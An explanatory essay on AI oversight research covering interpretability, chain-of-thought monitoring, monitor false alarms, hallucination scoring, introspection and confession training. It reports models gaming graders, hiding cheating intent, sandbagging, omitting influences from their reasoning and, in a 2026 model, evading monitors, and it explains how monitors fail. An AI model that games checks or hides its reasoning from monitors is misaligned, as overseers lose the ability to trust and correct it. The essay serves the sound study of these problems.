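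In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the effort to reverse-engineer neural networks rests on a mistake. They say that neural networks are complex systems, which scientists don't study from the smallest parts upwards. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by following individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that no explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind could capture what a leading model's terabytes of weights do. A summary would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

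They support this with the field's record:

- Saliency maps are supposed to show which parts of an image led to a classifier's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values.
- In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. With a different collection of texts, the pattern disappeared.
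- A DeepMind team spent months on one ability of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The components it identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results. At detecting harmful intent in users' messages, they did worse than a simple baseline.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". That looks too harsh after the work of 2026, since Anthropic learned something about its own model from the blackmail experiment that it had not learned by watching the model's behaviour. Their argument from size is also weaker than it seems. A complete explanation of a model can't fit in a paragraph, but auditors often need to answer only a narrow question, such as whether the model has recognised a test.

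The record of sparse autoencoders is more damaging, but mainly to the hope of explaining a network completely. Simple methods can succeed where complicated ones fail. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as boring but effective. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour *representation engineering*, which reads and adjusts patterns across many neurons without tracing how the network produces them. Probes work on much the same principle, and the Jacobian lens is closer to representation engineering than to a neuron-by-neuron map. Both sides therefore accept that researchers can read something useful from a model's internals, but they disagree about whether anyone will be able to read everything.

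Nanda has largely joined the sceptics on that question. Wiblin, summarising the same interview, describes the most ambitious version of the project as "probably dead". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, published in December, Nanda (2025) said that his team had moved from complete reverse-engineering to smaller problems on which it could measure success with current models. One of his reasons was an Anthropic study of test recognition in Claude Sonnet, in which adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

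### How much a partial reading helps

Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability, as one safeguard among several. A rough, hypothetical calculation shows how much it could contribute. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have a dangerous aim, and that an audit flags 60 of them but also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 safe ones. A flagged model then has a 57% chance of being dangerous, up from 10%. A model that passes still has a 4.5% chance. Passing cuts the risk by more than half, but leaves it far higher than most people would accept when boarding an aeroplane. The numbers here are invented, and nobody can yet measure the real detection rate.

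Probes also take almost no compute to run. Imagine that 10 of every million responses are deceptive, and that a probe catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms for 10 real ones. A flag alone would be useless for judging whether a response is deceptive, but the probe would cut the number of responses needing a slower and more expensive check from a million to about 10,000. Babcock and colleagues described a similar idea in 2017, when they proposed tripwires that monitor the content of a system's thoughts. A 99% success rate is optimistic, though. Nanda said he would be shocked if probes could reach more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations.

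Several imperfect checks are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. Interpretability could add such a check, because a model that has learned to give good answers in tests has not necessarily learned to hide its internal representation of the test. But some critics doubt that it is the best check to add. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argues that for almost anything people want from interpretability, they would probably do better without it. Nanda's suggestions include behavioural methods, such as editing a model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded that it isn't in a test. For early transformative systems, he considers monitoring that reasoning an easier gain than interpretability.

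Developers have to be careful about training on the results of any check they choose. Gurnee and colleagues found that they could change the J-space by training Claude to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" then appeared in its J-space during ordinary tasks, and its behaviour improved. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the new patterns, so the patterns had helped cause it. A developer who instead penalised a model every time "secretly" appeared in the lens might get a model without secrets, or one that represents them where the lens doesn't detect them, and the readings would look the same in both cases. Olah's proposal to train models on how they reach their answers therefore conflicts with his proposal to audit them, unless developers reserve at least one tool for the audit. *The Promise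 of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise supports using lie detectors in training only if they can withstand this kind of pressure, and judges that the research hasn't reached that point.

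## Does a model's written reasoning show what it is doing?

A chain of thought is much easier to read than a model's activations. But a model writes its reasoning the same way it writes everything else, and nothing guarantees that the text describes the calculations behind its answer. The best reason to trust the text is that a model can't solve a hard enough task without writing out its reasoning.

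### Thinking on paper

Most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper to multiply 4,738 by 6,291. A language model has a similar limit because of how its network is built. Nearly all leading models use a design called the *transformer*, which produces each token by passing information through a stack of layers in one direction. A late layer can't send its result back to an earlier layer for more work except as text, which happens when the model writes a token and then reads it as part of its input for the next one.

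Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer can perform one step of a calculation in which every step depends on the one before it. The model can finish an 80-step task in a single pass without writing anything down. A 1,000-step task takes at least ten passes, so the model has to write intermediate results into its text and read them back at least nine times.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) based their case for monitoring on this limit in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with about 40 authors, including Nanda and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They argue that the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's systems, probably require long planning, some of which a model would have to do in its chain of thought. They call this the *necessity* to think out loud. Models also have a *propensity* to think out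 loud, often writing down reasoning they could have done silently. This habit helps a monitor catch careless misbehaviour, but a model could lose it without becoming less capable.

Developers also usually train reasoning models by rewarding the final answer, whatever reasoning led to it. A model penalised for announcing bad intentions to users may therefore still write them in its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so.

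The argument from necessity shows only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and that part could look innocent. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a LessWrong commentary on a later OpenAI model, compares this to plotting a revolution with a notebook that the secret police will read. The plotter can still use the notebook for train times, as long as he or she keeps the plan out of it.

### What the opportunity depends on

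Korbak and colleagues call monitorability a "fragile" opportunity because it depends on how developers currently build and train models. They name several ways to lose it:

- Developers might train much more heavily on right answers alone. Nothing in such training rewards readable English, and in earlier experiments models drifted away from it.
- They might reward or penalise the reasoning itself, for instance to make it shorter or more polite.
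- They might put pressure on it indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training an answer to look good can change the reasoning too.
- They might adopt a new architecture that lets a model think for longer without writing.

They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results with each new model, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. If a model became harder to monitor during training, its developer might go back to an earlier version. They made no recommendation about showing the reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but a company whose customers read all the reasoning would be under pressure to make it look respectable, which could make it less informative.

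### What models leave out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models omit from their written reasoning something that affected their answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the option in the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch, so accurate reasoning would mention the hint. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

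They also trained a model in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned reward. The model learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

These figures look hard to reconcile with Ozer and Nti's finding that agents recognised the faulty test in their reasoning in 97% of cheating episodes. The models were more than a year apart, which may explain some of the difference, but the tasks probably explain more. A model needs no working memory to pick the option that a hint points to, whereas an agent that writes a program around a faulty test has to work out what the test requires. Chen's results show that propensity is unreliable, but they are much weaker evidence about tasks that a model can't complete without writing out its reasoning.

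Chen and colleagues measured *faithfulness*, or whether the written reasoning matches the real process. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI measures monitorability instead. A model doing a long multiplication might use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its written reasoning is then not completely faithful, but a monitor that has the same fact available can still follow it. A monitor can fail because the reasoning leaves out important information or because the monitor can't interpret what is written. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes a similar distinction between coverage and legibility, and proposes using an ordinary language model to score both cheaply.

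### Why graders shouldn't see the reasoning

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a second language model could detect a model's cheating by reading its written reasoning. But when Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised "bad thoughts", such as plans to cheat, during training, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model hid its intent.

A simple set of rewards shows why. Suppose that a model earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 1 point if its reasoning mentions cheating, and that it can't pass honestly:

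| What the model does | Points for tests | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails honestly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training favours whatever scores highest, which here is cheating without mentioning it. The penalty would work as intended only if the grader could also detect unmentioned cheating, and then the grader wouldn't need the reasoning to catch it.

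Developers can avoid this by showing the grader only the model's answer and actions. The model then gains nothing by making its reasoning look better, so the reasoning stays useful to a separate monitor. To keep bad thoughts visible, the developer has to leave them unpenalized in training and address the cheating another way, such as by fixing the faulty tests. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI aims to avoid strong direct pressure on the reasoning.

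Even this separation can fail. Korbak and colleagues note that if developers use a monitor to find and repair every loophole that models write about, the surviving loopholes will be the ones models exploit without mentioning them. OpenAI also discovered that it had accidentally let graders see the reasoning while training some models. It investigated and concluded that this probably hadn't affected the models' monitorability much. Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. That is fairly reassuring, but the incident shows that outsiders can't simply assume a company has followed its own rule.

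Korbak and colleagues accept that the rule may have exceptions. They say that supervising a model's reasoning might improve its behaviour enough to justify some loss of monitorability, but that this is far from clear.

### Scoring a monitor

In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a set of tests for monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor with

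g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of good cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of bad cases and clears 95% of good ones scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0 because it clears no good cases.

Some of the tests resemble Chen's experiment. Researchers run a model 30 times on a problem and 30 times on the same problem with something added that might change the model's behaviour. Suppose the model gives a particular wrong answer in 3 of the ordinary runs and 21 of the altered ones. About three of those 21 would have happened anyway, so the addition accounts for about 18, and researchers shouldn't expect the monitor to find the addition's influence in all 21.

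Chance can distort these measurements. Even if the addition has no effect, the wrong answer will be more common in the altered runs about half the time. A monitor that looks for the addition's influence in those runs will correctly find none, but will get a low score. In a test of *sandbagging* (deliberately performing below one's ability), Guan and colleagues found that this error had made monitorability appear to fall late in one training run, when the model had mostly stopped sandbagging. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the other 40% to score the monitor.

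These tests measure what a model usually reveals, not whether it could reveal less if it tried. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a measure called *controllability*. The researchers told models to follow a rule in their reasoning, such as not using the word "chromosome" while working through a genetics question. A model that can't do this presumably can't keep a plot out of its reasoning either.

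The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most models failed badly when told to control how they wrote their reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, wrote "Oops" when it noticed, and then used it four more times. Reinforcement learning had reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten, which suggested that further training would keep models easy to read.

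### GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, OpenAI reported the opposite trend. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, better able to control its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the researchers' rules 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The test had more than 13,000 tasks, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

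According to the system card, as *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes and describes it, Astra's reasoning revealed less by default, mainly because the model wrote less of it. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning and also gave it a harmful task, it shortened its reasoning disproportionately. Financial Express reports that the model wrote no reasoning in some successful simulated attacks.

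Most of the worst results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitor, so they show what Astra can do more than what it is inclined to do. Under those instructions, it could sandbag undetected and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". But in a few cases Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew about the monitor, which Sol had not done.

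Other results are more encouraging. OpenAI also asked Astra to solve extra maths problems secretly while working on something else. It could solve them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This inference is too generous because, as the notebook example shows, a model may need to write something down to carry out a harmful task, but what it needs to write may not be incriminating.

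Astra's actions also remained easy to monitor. A monitor with access only to its actions did better than it had with earlier models, and one with access to everything was hard to evade. Monitoring actions protects fairly well against destructive acts, but not against sandbagging, which depends on what the model chose not to do. When nobody had told Astra to hide anything, its reasoning could still be revealing. In simulated hacking exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra completed an attack on outside targets in 29.2% of runs, and often recognised the task's limits in its reasoning before exceeding them.

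OpenAI also says that Astra is better behaved than Sol, and reports that it received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation with over 54,000 coding tasks. If those flags depended partly on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could have occurred because Astra writes less reasoning rather than because it behaves better. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because monitoring of actions also improved. The same problem affects OpenAI's measure of "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to emphasise that the measure counts only the metagaming that a model writes down.

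### Why monitorability fell

Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 position paper, had worked on Astra at OpenAI. He attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence rather than to direct pressure on the reasoning or changes in architecture. A more capable model can solve more of a problem without writing out the steps, as a good mathematician can.

*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the fall but argues that the fall is too large for capability alone to explain. Astra's training text may include many descriptions of AI companies reading their models' reasoning, which could teach a model to be careful. The AI Security Institute also estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person about 30 minutes. The commentary puts the figure expected from Astra's general ability at five to nine minutes. The institute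 cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would make the estimate too high.

The architecture is the most disputed cause. Astra makes some use of a *looped* transformer, which passes information through the same layers more than once before writing a token. If the 100-layer network in the earlier example ran its layers ten times per token, it could finish the 1,000-step task without writing anything. OpenAI says that Astra uses only a little looping and that the effect has been small. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that the precedent worried them more than Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts AI's effects, warned that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry-wide standard.

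Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides of this argument wrote the 2025 warning together. One of them is Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

In November, an OpenAI team that included Pachocki (2026) gave a fuller explanation in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle*. Models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning if they predict text better after initial training or have certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The team expects this reasoning to become harder to monitor as models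 become more intelligent. Their explanation gives architecture a larger role than Korbak did in September, and their finding about reinforcement learning differs from the one in March. The trend reversed within a year, so it is a poor basis for confident predictions, including pessimistic ones.

The study measured how well models can reason silently and control their reasoning. Neither ability is the same as hiding misbehaviour. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests models with more control were no better at evading monitors. It also describes an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. Developers can therefore gain some monitorability by choosing the smaller model, but the extra computing gives a company serving millions of requests a strong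 reason not to.

Training might also restore some of it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for how much it tells a reader about the model's output. If a reader would otherwise give even odds that the model will refuse a request, reasoning that settles the question supplies one bit of information. No monitor judges whether the reasoning is good or bad, so making it look innocent doesn't increase the reward. The method improved monitorability in all three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. It puts pressure on the reasoning, which the 2025 paper warned about, but in a direction that should help. However, reasoning can predict what a model will do without revealing why, and a model with a motive to hide might be harder to repair than one that researchers had altered for an experiment.

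### Ten thousand false alarms

A monitor that can read the reasoning perfectly well may still overwhelm the people who use it. Suppose that agents take a million actions, of which 100 are bad. The monitor catches 95% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
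| All actions | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one in 100 of this monitor's flags identifies an actual bad action. The monitor would still score 0.94 out of 1 on OpenAI's measure, g-mean², because that measure does not depend on how rare bad actions are.

If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, the 10,094 flags take about 840 hours, or a working week for 21 people. These reviewers will dismiss about 105 false alarms for every real case, and the experience of Claude Code's users suggests that their attention won't last. If tired reviewers dismiss 30% of the real cases, the system catches about 67 bad actions instead of 95. Reviewers also need to understand the work well enough to tell an unusual but legitimate step from a harmful one. In *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI warns developers that a flag means only that someone needs to review the agent's actions, not that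 the agent did anything wrong.

Raising the monitor's threshold for flagging an action would reduce the false alarms but let more bad actions through. A better option is to use the monitor as a first screen, like the probes, and send its flags to a more careful automated reviewer. If the reviewer keeps 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, people receive about 90 real cases and 100 false ones, few enough to spend an hour on each. OpenAI uses several such layers, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The gain will be smaller if the monitor and reviewer are both language models that make the same mistakes.

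Some flagged responses don't need human review. Korbak and colleagues note that if running the model again takes little compute, the system can discard a suspicious response and generate another. If 1% of responses are flagged, this increases compute by about 1%. This works for a draft answer, but not for an action that an agent has already taken.

The number of alerts can be manageable. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations, or seven a day, raised alerts that needed human review, and many of those came from deliberate tests. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of 20 million runs would have raised 200,000 false alerts. But a low number of alerts doesn't show how much the monitor missed.

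Estimating that requires reviewing activity that raised no alarm. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* says that OpenAI further reviews a random 5% of the activity that passes its cheapest screen, while its most advanced training runs and internal coding work skip that screen and go straight to an AI reviewer. But random checks easily miss rare actions. In Carlsmith's example, checking a random 5% of the unflagged actions would add almost 50,000 checks and have only a 23% chance of including any of the five bad actions that the monitor missed.

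The five bad actions a monitor misses may also be the worst of the 100. Suppose that 90 of the actions are careless and 10 are deliberate attempts to deceive the monitor. If it catches all the careless ones and half of the deliberate ones, it still catches 95% overall. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend testing monitors against adversaries who try to evade them, as OpenAI did with Astra.

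## Can a model be trained to admit its limits and its faults?

Monitors would have less to find if models reported their own problems accurately. A candid model would accurately report its confidence in factual claims, its abilities, its reasons for acting, and its mistakes during a task. Developers can train each kind of report only as well as they can check it. They can check a date against a reference book and a reported mistake against a log of the agent's actions, but they have much less evidence for checking a model's explanation of why it acted.

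### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call confident, plausible falsehoods like these *hallucinations*.

The trouble starts in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate an enormous collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't read. But if the text nearly always follows "was born on" with a date, a good imitator will supply a date too. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often such a model is wrong about facts of this kind:

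error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. If 20% of a billion birthday facts appear only once, there are 364 possible wrong dates, and the model is perfectly calibrated, it will be wrong at least 18.9% of the time, though the proof allows a 1% chance of an exception. Facts that appear once matter because they indicate how many facts the text left out. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to see many new ones.

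Good calibration can lead to errors here because the formula concerns the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text, not the confidence it expresses to a user. A program that looks up answers in a database and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor imitation of the text. So the proof shows that hallucination is inevitable in models that have had only the first stage of training, but it doesn't show this for models trained further.

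Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 also said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, when it contains one. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing, spelled the word out and counted correctly. More reasoning can fix a counting mistake but can't supply a birthday that wasn't in the model's training data, so the best answer there is "I don't know".

Later training could teach a model to give that answer, but it can also make the model's confidence less accurate. OpenAI found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards. Training methods have changed a lot since then, but the result suggests that a model can have usable information about its own uncertainty and stop expressing it.

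### Grading that rewards "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues blame much of this on how models are tested. Two models might each know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions. One answers "I don't know" to the remaining 30, while the other guesses and gets 6 of them right. Under right-or-wrong grading, the first scores 70 and the guesser scores 76. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it lower than a passable answer containing a hallucination.

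Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and score the answers as follows:

- a right answer earns 1 point;
- "I don't know" earns 0;
- a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 for answering, so it does better to decline. One that is 90% sure has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, so it should answer. At 75% it makes no difference. Under this rule, the guesser in the earlier example gets 76 − 24 × 3 = 4 points, and the candid model still gets 70.

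The question has to state the threshold because the right amount of caution depends on the use. Someone brainstorming names for a shop wants suggestions even if they are probably bad, while someone checking a drug dose doesn't want an answer that is probably wrong. If the penalty is secret, a model can only guess how cautious to be. Stating it also lets researchers ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model declines more of them as the penalty rises. They learn less from each answer than they would with a proper scoring rule like the one for the counterfactual oracle, which rewards reporting an exact probability. But most users want an answer or an admission of ignorance, so the test measures something close to the behaviour that matters.

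Published figures show how little models gained from declining, at least in mid-2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the documentation for an agent released that July, compares it with an earlier model, o3, on two sets of factual questions. Both could browse the web. The last two columns are calculated from OpenAI's figures, on the assumption that the models declined every question they got neither right nor wrong:

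| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points per question at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | ChatGPT agent | 91.4% | 7.9% | 0.7% | 0.68 |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 95.4% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.82 |
| PersonQA | ChatGPT agent | 94.3% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 0.81 |
| PersonQA | o3 | 96.6% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 0.89 |

In every row, the model answered wrongly more often than it declined to answer. The new scoring also widens the gap between the two models on SimpleQA from 4 points in 100 to 14. The models weren't told about a penalty, and might have declined more often if they had been. Newer models may also behave differently. The figures don't measure calibration, which would require a record of how confident the models were.

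Some of the agent's answers that were marked wrong may have been right. OpenAI investigated the agent's lower score and found cases where its more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the answer key, such as errors in Wikipedia. A model trained on that key would get a higher reward for repeating a Wikipedia error than for correcting it.

Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much, because the main benchmarks would still reward guessing. This may underrate the influence of customers, who also want to avoid a model that makes things up. But a company that trains its model to decline to answer when unsure drops on the leaderboards immediately, while its reputation improves slowly. Changing how the main benchmarks are scored is easier by comparison and requires no new science.

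### What a model can report about itself

When a user asks a coding agent why it chose a method, its fluent answer may be true, or it may be the kind of reason a programmer would typically give. Models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can imitate such descriptions whether or not they have any access to their own workings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a sceptical paper, cites psychological research from the 1970s showing that people also often invent explanations for their own behaviour.

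Even a correct self-description can come from memory. For example, a model may describe itself as a transformer because its developers trained it to. To count as introspection, a report has to depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. It also shouldn't be something the model could have inferred from its own output.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Claude models by changing the internal state directly, a method called *concept injection*:

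1. Record the model's activations when someone asks it about a word such as "dust", and subtract its average activations for other words. The result is a pattern that represents dust.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the pattern to the model's activations while it answers.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, says that a thought is present, names the concept correctly, and reports the detection before mentioning the word.

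The last requirement rules out cases where a model starts talking about dust and then infers the answer from its own words. In one failed trial, for example, the model denied detecting anything, immediately mentioned amphitheatres, and then corrected itself.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injection also didn't make the model say "yes" to unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", so the patterns weren't simply making it agreeable.

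A "yes" from such a model is therefore informative, but a "no" is very weak evidence that no thought was injected. If a thought is injected half the time and the model notices 20% of them without false alarms, then when it says "no" there is still a 44% chance that one is present. Even a model that correctly named a concept might add that the thought felt too intense or stood out unnaturally, which the experiment cannot check. Lindsey suspects that many of these details are embellishments.

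Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the question of why a model acted. The researchers put the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense, then asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. But if they had also injected the "bread" pattern into its earlier activations, it accepted the word as its own choice. The model evidently drew on some trace of its earlier state, which is more than many sceptics would have expected. But the researchers had written the word, so a report can depend on a real internal state and still be wrong about what caused the action.

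A later paper, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), gives some idea of how detection happens in models whose weights anyone can download. Before the later stages of training, Google's Gemma3-27B reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. A second model, OLMo, began to tell the difference after training on pairs of better and worse answers. In the trained Gemma, certain features produce the answer "no" by default, and other features suppress them when the activations are abnormal.

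The same study found that ordinary training probably hides some of this ability. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. It both detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. The researchers suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts, and that this habit interferes with accurate reports as well as inaccurate ones. A small trained adjustment raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts the training hadn't included, without increasing false alarms. Developers could therefore probably improve models' self-reports, at least about injected concepts.

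Researchers dispute whether any of this is introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* shows that in one earlier experiment, a simple analysis of the input could predict the labels that models were supposed to be reading from their internal states. It also cites work by Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that models notice that something is abnormal but can't identify what it is. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports evidence against a strong version of that claim. In its experiment, a concept was injected during one part of a conversation and removed before the model was asked about it, so the written conversation was the same whichever concept was used. When Qwen-32B had to choose among nine concepts, its answers carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the right one, compared with about 3.2 bits for perfect identification.

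The paper's modest explanation is that a trace of the injected pattern persists and the model reads it later to answer. This may be a long way from self-awareness, but a safety team only needs the model's reports to change when its internal state changes, as a fuel gauge's reading changes with the fuel level.

The bigger problem is that a model able to detect a planted concept such as "bread" may still be unable to report its real motives. Injection is unlike anything that happens to a model in normal use, and the evidence from more natural questions is weaker. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a model trained to predict its own behaviour that did so better than a second model trained on records of the same behaviour, which suggests the first had some inside knowledge. In another experiment, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their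 own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The survey calls the overall results mixed, which seems fair. Models' written reasoning is also an unreliable guide, since it often leaves out a hint that changed their answer.

Better introspection wouldn't necessarily make models more candid, either. Lindsey notes that a model with more accurate knowledge of its own states might be better at deception. Reporting a motive requires both self-knowledge and a willingness to disclose it, and these experiments mainly train or measure self-knowledge.

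### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI has tried to train a model to be willing to admit its faults. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, when prompted after answering, writes a separate report on its own conduct, which OpenAI calls a *confession*. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult decisions. Another model scores the confession only for honesty. Neither the confession nor its score affects the reward for the answer.

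In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and keep what it gained. If cheating earns 1 point for the answer and an honest confession earns another, a model that cheats and admits it gets 2 points. One that cheats and denies it gets only 1, as long as the judge sees through the denial. A model that behaved well also earns the confession point by truthfully saying so, so it has no extra reason to cheat. By contrast, when training penalises bad thoughts in a chain of thought, a model can gain by leaving them out.

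In one of OpenAI's examples, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It couldn't count reliably as it wrote, so it put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, apparently to satisfy the grader. In its confession, it wrote that it had not complied and that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the chance that it broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. The share of faults that went unconfessed is higher, because OpenAI's figure also counts the cases in which the model did nothing wrong. For example, the model would have hidden or missed 8.8% of its faults if it misbehaved in half of all cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them. The average alone doesn't show how often the model confesses after misbehaving, which is what a safety team most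 wants to know.

OpenAI attributes almost all of the misses to confusion. Either the instructions were ambiguous, or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. That is better than deliberate lying, but it limits what confessions can do, because a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed.

In a more encouraging experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool, both for its answers and for its confessions. As training went on, the model learned to fool the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will withstand the judge's questions. If so, confession training can work even when the trainers don't know whether the model misbehaved.

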